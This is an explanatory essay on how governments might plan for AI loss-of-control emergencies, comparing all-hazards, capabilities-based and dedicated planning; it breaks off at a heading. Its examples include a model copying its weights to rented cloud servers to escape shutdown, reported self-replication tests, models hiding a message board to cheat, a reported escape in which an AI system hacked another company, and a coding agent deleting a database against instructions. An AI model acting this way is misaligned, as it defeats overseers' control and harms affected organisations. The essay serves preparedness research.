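# General emergency planning or a dedicated plan for AI loss of control

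## The planning question and what loss of control means

Emergency planning is the work a government does before a disaster so that people know who is in charge, what the law lets them do and what staff and equipment they can call on. Most of it is general, with the same command centres, warning systems, shelters and hospitals used for floods, earthquakes and chemical spills. Researchers have recently begun to ask how much this general planning would help if an advanced AI system escaped its operators' control and kept acting, and what a government would have to add. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early case for such preparation in the United States. They treated loss of control as one of three AI threats to plan for, and drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where planners also do not know when a threat will come or exactly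 what form it will take.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the question with a case in which an AI company has trained a new model but not released it. The model's weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and they are the main thing anyone needs to run the model elsewhere. The model copies its weights to rented cloud computers and keeps running there. The company can switch off its own servers, but this doesn't stop the copy.

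The case is less far-fetched than it was at the start of 2026. That February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review of AI risks, judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks for cloud computing. By October, the AI company Anthropic had run simplified tests in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Anthropic had removed some security steps, so the tests don't show how a model would fare against a real provider's checks. Anthropic also warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves on small devices, and that such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down", as ABC News reported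 in *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

An official who hears about the copied model faces several questions at once, including who detects it. The developer or the cloud provider probably does, if anyone does. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. Developers can miss things. OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that models under test had set up a secret message board to swap ideas for cheating, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

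A cybersecurity agency, the police, an emergency management agency and an AI safety institute could each claim responsibility for handling a loss of AI control, or each wait for another to take it. In the United Kingdom, Mengesha and colleagues found that no one was named as responsible for working out what departments must be able to do together in an AI crisis.

Somebody must also have the power to get information from the cloud provider and order a shutdown, possibly before the model has visibly harmed anyone, and somebody must have the skill to find every copy and confirm that it has stopped. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls, malware detection and other standard security tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

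### Three ways to prepare

In all-hazards planning, a government builds the functions that most disasters require, such as command, communication, shelter and medical care, and uses them whatever the cause. In the United States, this approach grew partly out of Cold War civil defence. For the copied model, it would provide an incident commander, a channel for public warnings and help for anyone the model's actions harmed.

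In capabilities-based planning, planners consider a wide range of possible futures and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each. They then invest in abilities that would help in many of these futures or guard against the worst, rather than planning around the most likely one. They use scenarios as test cases. The US government, for example, wrote its *National Planning Scenarios*, a set of fifteen imagined disasters, as a first step in this kind of planning.

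A dedicated plan covers one kind of emergency, with its own scenarios, triggers, legal powers and responders. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that most existing work deals with preventing loss of control and very little with what to do once it has happened.

A government can combine all three. A general plan can include a hazard-specific annex, a supplement that covers only what one hazard needs beyond the common functions. The United States already mixes approaches for nuclear power. The *National Planning Scenarios* omit severe reactor accidents, partly because federal rules already required thorough emergency planning at each plant, and partly because a scenario for a nuclear plant does not transfer to other facilities, such as a chemical works. China has included AI in its general framework. According to *Emergency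 Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The dispute is therefore over what a government must add to a general plan, and how much of the addition only an AI emergency would need.

### What counts as loss of control

Whether AI loss of control needs a dedicated plan depends on which events count, and definitions differ. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Somani and colleagues use the term when human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Their definition applies regardless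 of how hard it is to regain control.

Suppose the copied model sits in one account at one cloud provider. After two days the provider notices odd activity, and an engineer closes the account. Oversight failed, and the results could have been catastrophic, so the event fits the RAND definition. It does not fit the stricter definition in the international report, because regaining control took a few hours' work. If the model had instead spent those two days copying itself to several hundred machines, under different names, in a dozen countries, the event would fit both definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes a breach in July 2026 in which an OpenAI system escaped control and hacked another company, Hugging Face. That breach arguably meets the RAND definition but not the international report's.

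Some legal texts define loss of control broadly enough to include much less serious events. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill of September 2025 that counts an AI system behaving contrary to human instruction, or operating beyond its intended scope, as loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that, read literally, the European wording would already cover a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Such an incident would harm the company but would hardly justify convening a national crisis team.

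The narrow definition is more useful for deciding what emergency plans to write, and Gruetzemacher adopts it because it limits the subject to catastrophic cases. But whether regaining control is "extremely costly" becomes clear only once someone has tried. On the first morning the official cannot tell the two versions of the copied model apart, so the definition cannot also serve as the trigger for action. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds anywhere for when such an incident should set off an emergency response.

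Bengio and colleagues also set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they gradually lose control. An emergency plan would have little to respond to, because the loss has no clear starting point. Experts disagree widely even about active loss of control. Some consider extinction a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would have to hold together: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the access and opportunity. Much of the disagreement is about whether and when all three will hold.

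### Three grades of severity

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to sort the confusion out by looking at the scenarios people actually describe. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they derived three grades:

- **Deviation**: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here.
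- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage or suffering, with containment difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control**: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not regard a deviation as loss of control proper, so the line between a deviation and the bounded grade determines what counts as loss of control. They based that line on the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 survey led by the US Department of Homeland Security of the natural, technological and human-caused hazards that most threatened the country. The assessment set the level of loss at which each type of hazard became a national event. For earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the threshold was $100 million in direct economic losses. For cyberattacks on data, it was $1 billion. Stix and colleagues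 chose the highest figure, $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion.

They then placed each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic, with damage of $1 scoring 0 and damage of $550 trillion, the highest estimate, scoring 100. The $1.4 billion line therefore falls at 62, although it is only about one four-hundred-thousandth of the maximum. All 12 scenarios lie above the line, eight of them bounded and four strict, and the least damaging comes to about $30 billion. So choosing $1 billion over $100 million did not change how the scenarios were sorted. It would matter for a real incident that cost, say, $500 million, which would be a national event by the hurricane standard but only a deviation by the stolen-data standard.

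The copied model shows a weakness in the method. The grades are meant to rest on two measures, severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. They call the two "quasi-equivalent" for their 12 scenarios, which is reasonable when the outcome is already known. But a model that has spread to hundreds of machines without yet doing damage is highly persistent, and the dollar estimate alone would grade it as only a deviation. Stix and colleagues do acknowledge that loss of control can develop gradually and that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events. The grades are a good guide to which outcomes deserve a national plan, but they don't help an official much in deciding when to act.

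Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, offer a warning scale that runs from level 0, where there are no signs, to level 5. At level 1, signs appear only in research settings, and at level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use. Level 4 requires widespread incidents, several kinds of warning sign in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have broken down, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale. The scale suits the gradual onset that its designers think most likely, but it suits the copied model less well, since one sudden escape could defeat every attempt at correction before any widespread pattern or large-scale harm appeared.

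The grades also show where a response plan can help. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes two cases within the international report's definition. If regaining control is extremely costly, a government needs plans for response and recovery. If it is impossible, such plans are pointless and only work done beforehand is useful, such as hardening infrastructure so that regaining control would be costly rather than impossible.

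### Phases, plans, capabilities and authorities

Emergency managers commonly divide their work into prevention, preparedness, response and recovery, though the lists of phases vary. *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (2026), by the American research organisation CNA, uses the last three to describe how the United States organised during the Cold War for an attack on its own territory.

For the copied model, prevention means the security that keeps the weights on the developer's machines and the limits on what the model may do there. Preparedness is everything a government arranges before an escape, including a lead agency, contacts at the cloud providers, draft legal orders and exercises. Response begins when someone raises the alarm. It includes consequence management, which deals with harm to people, services and property. It also includes stopping the cause by finding and shutting down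 the running model and its copies. Recovery restores what the model, or the effort to stop it, has damaged.

Response and recovery are harder to separate here than after an earthquake, because an AI system could wait for responders to leave before acting again. Gruetzemacher splits response into two steps: containment, which ends the system's freedom to operate even if copies survive, and neutralisation, which then removes the threat. If a government reconnects networks while a working copy remains, it has to start the response again.

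The terms "plan", "capability" and "authority" are also easy to confuse. A plan sets out who will do what, in what order and on what signal. A capability is the practical ability to do it. Mengesha and colleagues write each capability as a function paired with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "compute" means the ability to cut a system off from the computers it runs on. They reserve "capacity" for how much of an ability a particular government has. An authority is the legal power to use the capability, including on someone else's property if necessary.

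A government can have any of the three without the others. Its engineers might be able to trace the copied model within hours, but it might have no right to demand a cloud provider's customer records. It might have broad power to order shutdowns but nobody who can tell which machines to shut down. Or it might have a plan that assigns both jobs to an agency with neither the staff nor the power to do them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) sees something of this last problem in the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It considers the plan an ambitious foundation for managing AI incidents, but still a "high-level blueprint" that leaves open how officials would carry it out and under what authorities.

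## All-hazards planning and the argument for it

The AI Action Plan leaves open how officials would act, but the United States has a detailed system for emergencies in general. It grew out of Cold War civil defence and federal relief after natural disasters, which President Jimmy Carter combined in 1979 to form the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly in FEMA Review Council Report* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the American response to disasters before then as "largely disorganized and reactive". In 1988 Congress passed the Stafford Act, which set out how a state asks for federal help. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FEMA lost its independence and became part of the new Department of Homeland Security.

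Civil defence also paid for some of the research behind the doctrine. The Disaster Research Center, a group of sociologists based first at Ohio State University and later at the University of Delaware, began studying disasters in 1963. E. L. Quarantelli, one of its founders, wrote *Studies in Disaster Response and Planning* (1979) under a contract with the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, then the federal civil defence body.

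### Quarantelli's case for generic planning

Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, argued that planning should be "generic rather than agent specific". By "agent" he meant the cause of a disaster, such as a flood or a toxic gas. Many places planned separately for chemical accidents, nuclear plants and floods, often with a different organisation for each. He agreed that these hazards differ physically but thought most of the human and organisational problems do not depend on the cause. People decide whether to believe a warning and leave home in much the same way for a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout. After any of these disasters, survivors do most of the early search and rescue, and hospital staff tend to treat the less seriously injured first.

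He distinguished two kinds of demand in a disaster. Agent-generated demands come from the hazard. A flood creates a need for sandbags, for example, and a radiation leak creates a need for medical checks. Response-generated demands come from the effort to help. At a large fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990, researchers identified 346 organisations that were on site or had to pass through the police cordon. Someone has to divide tasks among so many groups, pass information between them and settle who decides what. A government can prepare for these demands well in advance because they arise in every disaster, but it can only partly plan for the demands of the hazard.

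Even the demands created by a particular hazard often call for the same few functions. Quarantelli took a list of six from another researcher, Ronald Perry: warning, evacuation, shelter, emergency medical care, search and rescue, and protection of property.

He did think some differences between disasters matter to planners, including how predictable and controllable a disaster is, how fast it starts, how long it lasts and how far it reaches. Most earthquakes and explosions give no warning, so they pose a similar planning problem despite their different causes. But chemicals can burn, explode, suffocate or pollute, so "chemical disaster" is not a very useful category. By the same reasoning, an emergency would not need a separate plan just because software caused it. The copied model would need separate treatment only if it spread or resisted control in ways that other disasters do not.

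Quarantelli concluded that planning should be mainly generic, with one organisation coordinating it for all kinds of disaster. He allowed for special provisions, such as procedures for decontaminating an area after a radiation leak. He expected generic planning to cost less, reduce duplication and gaps, and make the response more effective. He also saw a political advantage, since groups worried about different hazards could campaign together for one system.

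Two of his other recommendations are harder to apply to AI. He rejected the military model of command and control, and thought the question of who is in charge worried planners more than it did people in real disasters. His evidence came from communities where fire crews, hospitals and utilities already knew their jobs. No organisation is already responsible for tracking down copies of an AI model. He also argued that responders should get valid information before they act, and that speed should be a by-product of good planning. This is sound advice at a chemical fire, where rushing in can make matters worse, but waiting could do harm if a model is making new copies every hour.

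### How the American system works

FEMA sets out the present system in the *National Response Framework*, a guide to responding to emergencies of every type. The 2015 working draft of its third edition traces the framework back to the Federal Response Plan of 1992, which dealt mostly with federal agencies. Later versions brought in states, companies and charities. FEMA issued a fourth edition in 2019 with the same basic structure.

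The framework's main rule, tiered response, is that the lowest level of government able to handle an incident should do so. The 2015 draft sets out 15 core capabilities for response, including public warning, mass care, search and rescue, and operational communications. It also relies on emergency support functions, which group federal resources by the type of help they provide. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers coordinates public works, and the Department of Health and Human Services coordinates medical help.

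A companion document, the National Incident Management System, gives everyone the same terms and command structures, so that a crew from one state can work under a commander from another. At the scene, responders use the incident command system, in which an incident commander sets the objectives and separate sections handle operations, planning, logistics and finance. If several agencies share legal responsibility, their leaders can form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives.

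Suppose a river floods a small town. The fire chief takes command at the scene, and the town opens an emergency operations centre to find boats, buses and beds. When these run short, the town calls on its neighbours and the county, and then on the state. The governor can declare a state emergency, send the National Guard and borrow crews from other states. If this is not enough, the governor asks the president for a declaration under the Stafford Act, through FEMA's regional office. FEMA and state officials usually inspect the damage together, and FEMA advises the president. If the president approves the request, FEMA can assign tasks to other federal agencies, such as having the Army Corps of Engineers supply pumps, and the federal government pays part of the cost.

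The request comes from officials in a damaged place who know they need help. But the copied model might be running on rented computers in several states and countries before it damaged anything, so no mayor or governor would have a reason to make one. The framework also covers incidents without a Stafford Act declaration, so federal agencies could use the same structures on their own initiative, though they would first have to agree on which agency should begin.

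### The argument in three premises

The case for all-hazards planning can be put as follows:

1. Disasters create similar demands whatever their cause.
2. Nobody can reliably predict the next disaster.
3. One system that people practise works better than many plans that sit on a shelf.

Therefore, a government should build the common functions first.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If each disaster made very different demands, unpredictability would be a reason to write more special plans, and practising one response would be poor preparation for another. The conclusion is only about what to build first, and it allows for additions afterwards.

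### Do different disasters make the same demands?

*Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the demands of terrorism with those of natural and accidental disasters. GAO staff read the Department of Homeland Security's descriptions of 36 "target capabilities", the abilities the department wanted police, fire crews and other first responders to have, and judged whether each served all hazards or terrorism alone. Department officials reviewed the results and agreed with them.

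| Type of capability | Total | For terrorism only |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all types of work | 2 | 0 |
| Prevention | 5 | 5 |
| Protection | 5 | 1 |
| Response | 21 | 0 |
| Recovery | 3 | 0 |
| **All** | **36** | **6** |

Thirty of the 36 capabilities therefore served every kind of disaster. Five of the other six were prevention capabilities, which covered detecting dangerous materials, investigating terrorism, recognising threats, sharing information and analysing intelligence. The sixth was protecting critical infrastructure against attack, though GAO thought that many of the tasks involved would also help against storms and accidents.

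GAO also interviewed 69 first-responder departments, along with emergency management officials in ten states. Of the 54 departments that answered a question about response, 37 said responding to terrorism was similar to responding to other disasters. Of the 52 that answered about prevention, 29 said preventing terrorism was different from preventing other disasters. GAO chose the states for variety, so the answers do not represent the whole country. One expert described the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 as five familiar jobs at once: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

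The 30 in 36 figure depends partly on how the department drew up its list. It divided response into 21 capabilities, including separate ones for firefighting, medical supplies and volunteers, but prevention into only five. It also combined the response to weapons of mass destruction with the response to hazardous material spills, which made the combined capability all-hazards by definition. Officials told GAO that about 80% of the necessary tasks were common to all 15 national planning scenarios. But 12 of the 15 were terrorist attacks, so the figure is weaker evidence of overlap with natural disasters than it first appears.

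The tasks for terrorism and natural disasters overlapped almost completely in dealing with the damage. They differed in finding and stopping the people responsible, which has no equivalent in a plan for earthquakes because no one can stop an earthquake. A plan for AI loss of control would need to include stopping the system, which may still be running when responders arrive.

Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012) tested the premise in another way, by checking whether hospitals that were well prepared for one type of emergency were also well prepared for others. In *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, they scored 24 Israeli hospitals on three types of event: mass casualties, toxic chemicals, and biological events such as pandemics. Experts checked each hospital's written procedures and then visited to assess its training, staff knowledge and equipment.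 Scores for mass casualties had a correlation of 0.55 with scores for toxic events and 0.54 with scores for biological ones, while the correlation between toxic and biological events was 0.46. These correlations are moderate. At 0.55, a hospital's ranking on one type of event accounts for about 30% of the variation in rankings on the other.

Training and drills carried over best from one type of event to another. Hospitals with good drills for any one type tended to be better prepared for all three. Equipment carried over less, and good equipment for toxic events, such as protective masks, was associated with readiness for toxic events only.

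Adini and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not prove that preparing for one emergency improves readiness for another. A well-managed hospital may simply do everything better. Israel's health authorities had also told all hospitals to use similar principles for the three types of event, which would tend to make the scores for each type more alike. In *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, two US health officials, Marcozzi and Lurie (2012), welcomed the findings but wanted a shorter set of measures than the study's 490.

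Quarantelli himself applied the premise mainly to disasters. His 1994 principles mostly set aside catastrophes, which he thought needed somewhat different planning. After Hurricane Katrina, he argued again, in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, that a catastrophe differs in kind from a disaster, just as a disaster differs from an everyday emergency. In a catastrophe, a community can't count on most local organisations to keep working or on help arriving from nearby, as it can in a disaster. Research on floods and chemical fires gives little guidance for the worst of the loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected.

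### Can planners predict the next disaster?

The second premise is true of when disasters happen, but less true of which kinds happen. People in Florida know that another hurricane will come, though not when. Planners are less able to foresee hazards that are new or rare. Quarantelli warned in 1994 against planning for the last disaster, and suggested preparing for new kinds, including computer system failures and biotechnology accidents.

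American communities' forecasts show some signs of the habit he warned about. Each year they tell FEMA which threats they consider most likely. According to FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, they have named pandemics more often than floods or earthquakes since 2020, when COVID-19 spread worldwide, and they have put cyberattacks first since 2019. But when FEMA asked in 2023 which hazards would put the most strain on their capabilities, they chose earthquakes and hurricanes. A government that prepared only for the threat it considered most likely could therefore neglect one that would strain it more.

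AI loss of control is even harder to forecast, since there is no long record from which to calculate how often it happens. In its main findings, FEMA's report discusses AI as a tool that human adversaries might use for cyberattacks, propaganda or weapons. The difficulty of forecasting makes common functions attractive, because a warning system or a command structure is useful even when the forecast was wrong, though these functions may not be enough.

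### Does one practised system work better?

Quarantelli's third reason came from watching organisations that mistook a written plan for preparedness. He thought drills, agreements and personal contacts mattered more than the plan itself. He also thought that separate groups of planners often had little to do with one another. In the United States he saw one group around the police, another around hospitals and a third around the nuclear and chemical industries.

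The findings from the Israeli hospitals offer some support for a dedicated written procedure. Readiness for mass casualties was strongly linked to good drills but not significantly linked to good written procedures. For toxic and biological events, however, hospitals with good written procedures tended to be better prepared. Adini and colleagues suggest that experienced staff can manage a familiar emergency without consulting the manual, but need it when the event is unfamiliar. AI loss of control would be unfamiliar to almost everyone, so a written procedure for it could be worth having even if the general system works well.

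The evidence supports practice more clearly than it supports a single system. Neither Quarantelli's observations nor the hospital study compared one general system with several special ones that people practised equally often. The strongest argument for a single system is cost, because few governments could afford to drill a dozen separate plans every year.

### Planning for the top hazards

Bodas, Kirsch and Peleg (2020), in *Top hazards approach*, reject the idea that a common plan should come first. They accept that hazards have something in common, but object to the "artificial consolidation of dramatically different hazard scenarios". They think the all-hazards approach often prepares the public poorly. They propose that each area rank its hazards by local measures of risk, then prepare individually for the highest-ranked. They believe this would keep most of the savings of a general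 plan.

Their complaint is strongest where the public has to act. A household preparing for an earthquake fixes its shelves to the wall, while one preparing for a flood moves its valuables upstairs, and a general instruction to "be prepared" helps with neither. The complaint is weaker against common command and communication systems, which a town facing both hazards would still need. Their method also depends on ranking hazards reliably. A coastal town can rank hurricanes from decades of records, but anyone ranking AI loss of control would have to guess.

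Defenders of all-hazards planning can answer that it never ruled out special measures. Quarantelli allowed for them, and *A narrative literature review to inform the development of a health threats preparedness framework in Ireland* recommends combining common preparations with specific ones for chemical, biological and nuclear events. On this reading, the two sides mainly disagree about how to spend additional money.

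COVID-19 left the value of all-hazards planning in dispute. Peleg, Bodas and colleagues (2021), in *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning*, presented the pandemic as a challenge to the doctrine. *Evolving Disaster Response Practices during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which looks at India, Japan and the Philippines among other countries, attributes shortages in evacuation centres to planning for one hazard at a time. Disaster agencies had not planned for two emergencies at once, so when people had to leave their homes during the pandemic, the centres did not have enough masks, disinfectant, partitions or isolation rooms.

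### The US turn away from all-hazards planning

US policy has moved towards the critics of all-hazards planning. In *Executive Order 14239*, signed on 18 March 2025, President Donald Trump told officials to review critical infrastructure policies and recommend changes to "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". He also told them to review national preparedness and response policies, including the presidential directives behind the National Incident Management System and the national preparedness system, and recommend ways to "move away from an all-hazards approach". Trump called the government's lists of functions, including the emergency support functions, "overlapping and overbroad", and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes.

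The order did not itself abolish any of these arrangements. It called for recommendations and moved no duties or costs to state or local governments, according to the National Association of Counties' *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*. The order also did not define "risk-informed". The clearest indication of the term's meaning is the planned National Risk Register, which would quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and guide federal budgets. The register resembles the top-hazards idea at a national scale.

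The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy*, which the order required within 90 days, appeared in June 2026, about a year late. It states that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility", citing the rising cost of disasters to taxpayers. But costs can rise because disasters become more frequent or more property is exposed to them, so the trend alone is weak evidence of whether common functions work. The strategy also calls for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Officials could easily place AI loss of control among the latter, although the breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 made that harder to justify. An escape that nobody intended would also fit awkwardly in a register of "natural and malign" risks.

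FEMA itself came close to being abolished. Hersher (2026) reported in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* that David Richardson, who led the agency for part of 2025, worked to eliminate it but now says the administration has given up that goal. In May 2026, a council appointed by Trump approved long-delayed reforms. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the council wanted fewer staff, higher damage thresholds for federal aid, and lump-sum grants instead of repayment for individual repairs. The administration could raise the thresholds on its own, but many of the grant changes would probably need new laws. Aoun Angueira (2026) noted in *Trump-appointed FEMA review council proposes vast changes to federal disaster support* that the proposals stopped short of dismantling FEMA but could reduce the number of disasters that receive its support.

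In August, Cameron Hamilton became FEMA's first permanent administrator of Trump's second term (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) says that a memorandum Hamilton issued the next month on the agency's scope in effect redefined emergency management. In November, *Last Chance* (Richardson, 2026) described a leaked FEMA plan to wind down routine disaster aid within six months. Richardson supports the aim but predicts that the plan will fail, because officials are afraid to cut enough staff.

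*FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026) found in September that FEMA was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, but that states were still unsure how much support they could count on. An Associated Press analysis in July found that Trump was taking longer to approve requests and that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states (Scripps News, *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says*, 2026). FEMA has also cut back the information it publishes about requests. *Trump's FEMA Is Hiding Who It Leaves in the Lurch* (Stancil, 2026), written for an advocacy group critical of the administration, describes this as an attempt to make the agency's decisions harder to monitor. A governor seeking aid for the flooded town would now have to plan for a slow answer or a refusal, and so would a governor seeking disaster aid after an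 AI system had shut down the state's hospitals.

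## Capabilities-based planning and its need for scenarios

The planned National Risk Register would direct money to the hazards that officials rate as most serious. A government that no longer trusts common functions could instead use capabilities-based planning, which does not depend on predicting the next disaster or on all disasters making similar demands. The approach comes from the armed forces, which have to order ships and aircraft long before they know which war they will use them in.

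### From two wars to many

Paul Davis writes in his RAND monograph *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) that the Pentagon planned for nearly four decades around a "bounding threat". Planners described one or two wars in detail, including the enemy, the size of its forces and the amount of warning. They assumed that forces able to win those wars could handle other conflicts too. Davis calls such a fixed description a point scenario. He thinks the shortcut worked reasonably well while the Soviet Union existed, because the Soviets threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space. After the Soviet collapse, the Pentagon planned instead for two regional wars, one against Iraq and one against North Korea.

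By 2001 a senior defence official thought this pair of wars was a less useful guide than it had been ten years earlier, the military news service DVIDS reported in *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says*. In the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced a move from a "threat-based" to a "capabilities-based" model. Planners would pay more attention to how an enemy might fight than to who it might be. The department had largely finished the review before 11 September, and Rumsfeld took that day's attacks as confirmation of the new approach. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand also use capability concepts to plan their future forces, as Caudle notes in *Capabilities-based Planning*.

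Davis objected to point scenarios mainly because they looked like worst cases but often favored the defender in ways that planners overlooked. A huge enemy army takes time to assemble, for example, so a scenario with one usually gives the defender plenty of warning. A smaller attack without warning may be harder to stop.

### Davis's method

Davis defines capabilities-based planning as preparing for many possible challenges within a limited budget. Without that limit, officials could respond to uncertainty by preparing for everything.

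Planners begin with a long list of things that might happen. Davis's list of 15 ranged from a North Korean invasion of the South to an American attack on drug lords in Latin America. A name alone gives planners little information, so for each item they vary the details: who is allied with whom, what each side wants, how large and how good its forces are, the terrain and weather, and technical assumptions such as how fast an army moves. The resulting set of cases is the scenario space.

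Planners use these cases to work out which missions a commander might have to carry out. They define a mission by its result, such as halting an invasion quickly, rather than by equipment, such as tanks. Davis wanted senior officials to concentrate on difficult missions that nobody would otherwise prepare for. He saw no point in the defence secretary urging the air force to win control of the skies, since it would try to do that anyway.

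Planners then test different ways of carrying out each mission across the scenario space. In Davis's main example, the mission is to stop an invading army within 100 km using aircraft and missiles. He varied the army's speed (35 or 70 km a day), the number of armoured vehicles the defenders had to destroy (1,000 or 3,000) and how long enemy air defences kept the defenders from attacking (one day or five). He also varied how many aircraft the defenders started with and how many vehicles each aircraft destroyed per day. The defenders met the target only when several of these factors were favourable at once. If the air defences prevent attacks for five days, even the slower army covers 175 km before the first strike, however many aircraft the defenders have. Money for extra aircraft would be better spent on getting past the air defences sooner. A government dealing with the copied model could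 be in a similar position, with ample legal power to order shutdowns but no way to find the copies quickly enough.

Finally, officials choose within the budget. In Davis's example, which uses invented figures, a package of small bombs and an extra squadron of F-22 fighters get the same effectiveness score. The bombs cost $50 million and the squadron $600 million, so the bombs rank far higher. The scores depend on how much weight officials give to fighting different kinds of war, reassuring allies and managing the forces. Davis thinks officials can't leave these choices to a formula.

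### A capability that few emergencies need

All-hazards planning and capabilities-based planning often lead to the same purchases, such as good communications systems, which help in almost any emergency. They can differ on a capability that few emergencies need but that nothing else can replace.

Suppose a government compares 20 scenarios and can afford either better public warning equipment or a team able to trace and shut down copies of an AI model. The equipment would help somewhat in 18 scenarios, though officials could use radio and television instead. The team would help in only two, but the response to those two would fail without it. A planner who builds common functions first would buy the equipment. A capabilities-based planner would also consider how bad the two scenarios were and whether anyone else could do the team's job, and might well choose the team. In Mengesha and colleagues'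 pilot study of AI crises, one form of containment similarly rose to the top of the ranking once they counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome.

Capabilities-based planning may still rank the team low. A government that simply counted the scenarios in which each option helped would prefer the warning equipment. All-hazards planning could include the team, since Quarantelli accepted special provisions for particular hazards. But the principle of building common functions first gives officials little help in deciding which special provisions are worth paying for. Testing the options against scenarios makes that decision easier.

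### Fifteen scenarios for homeland security

After 2001, American officials brought the method into homeland security. The Homeland Security Council, the White House body that led the work, intended the fifteen National Planning Scenarios to be the "foundational structure" for national preparedness standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System*, officials also compiled a Universal Task List of about 1,600 things that people might have to do in such emergencies, and a shorter list of the capabilities needed to do them. An anthrax attack, for example, creates the task of handing out antibiotics, which requires a capability for distributing medical supplies. The capabilities list had 36 entries when GAO examined it in 2005 and 37 in the Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007).

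The method was harder to apply outside the armed forces. Caudle notes that the military version mainly serves a commander who must carry out specific missions. Homeland security has no such commander, because police, fire crews and hospitals belong to thousands of separate organisations.

The scenarios were twelve terrorist attacks, an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. In the month after Hurricane Katrina, Nextgov reported in *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) that state and local officials also criticised the department for including only two natural disasters. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the terrorism scenarios skewed the list of capabilities at the expense of other threats.

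The evidence for this is mixed. Most of the capabilities GAO compared served every kind of disaster, and GAO judged that the department's national preparedness goal supported an all-hazards approach. But GAO compared only capabilities already on the list, so the comparison could not show which ones were missing. For example, none of the fifteen scenarios involved an AI system acting without human direction, so planners using them had no reason to list the ability to track down such a system's copies.

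FEMA later replaced the list with the core capabilities of the National Preparedness Goal. The *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches each of the 37 old capabilities to a new one, although a few fit badly. Much of the old list therefore remained under other names. States and cities now choose their own scenarios in assessments for FEMA and set targets for what they should be able to do. A city could include an escaped AI system if its planners thought of that scenario.

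### The British assessment

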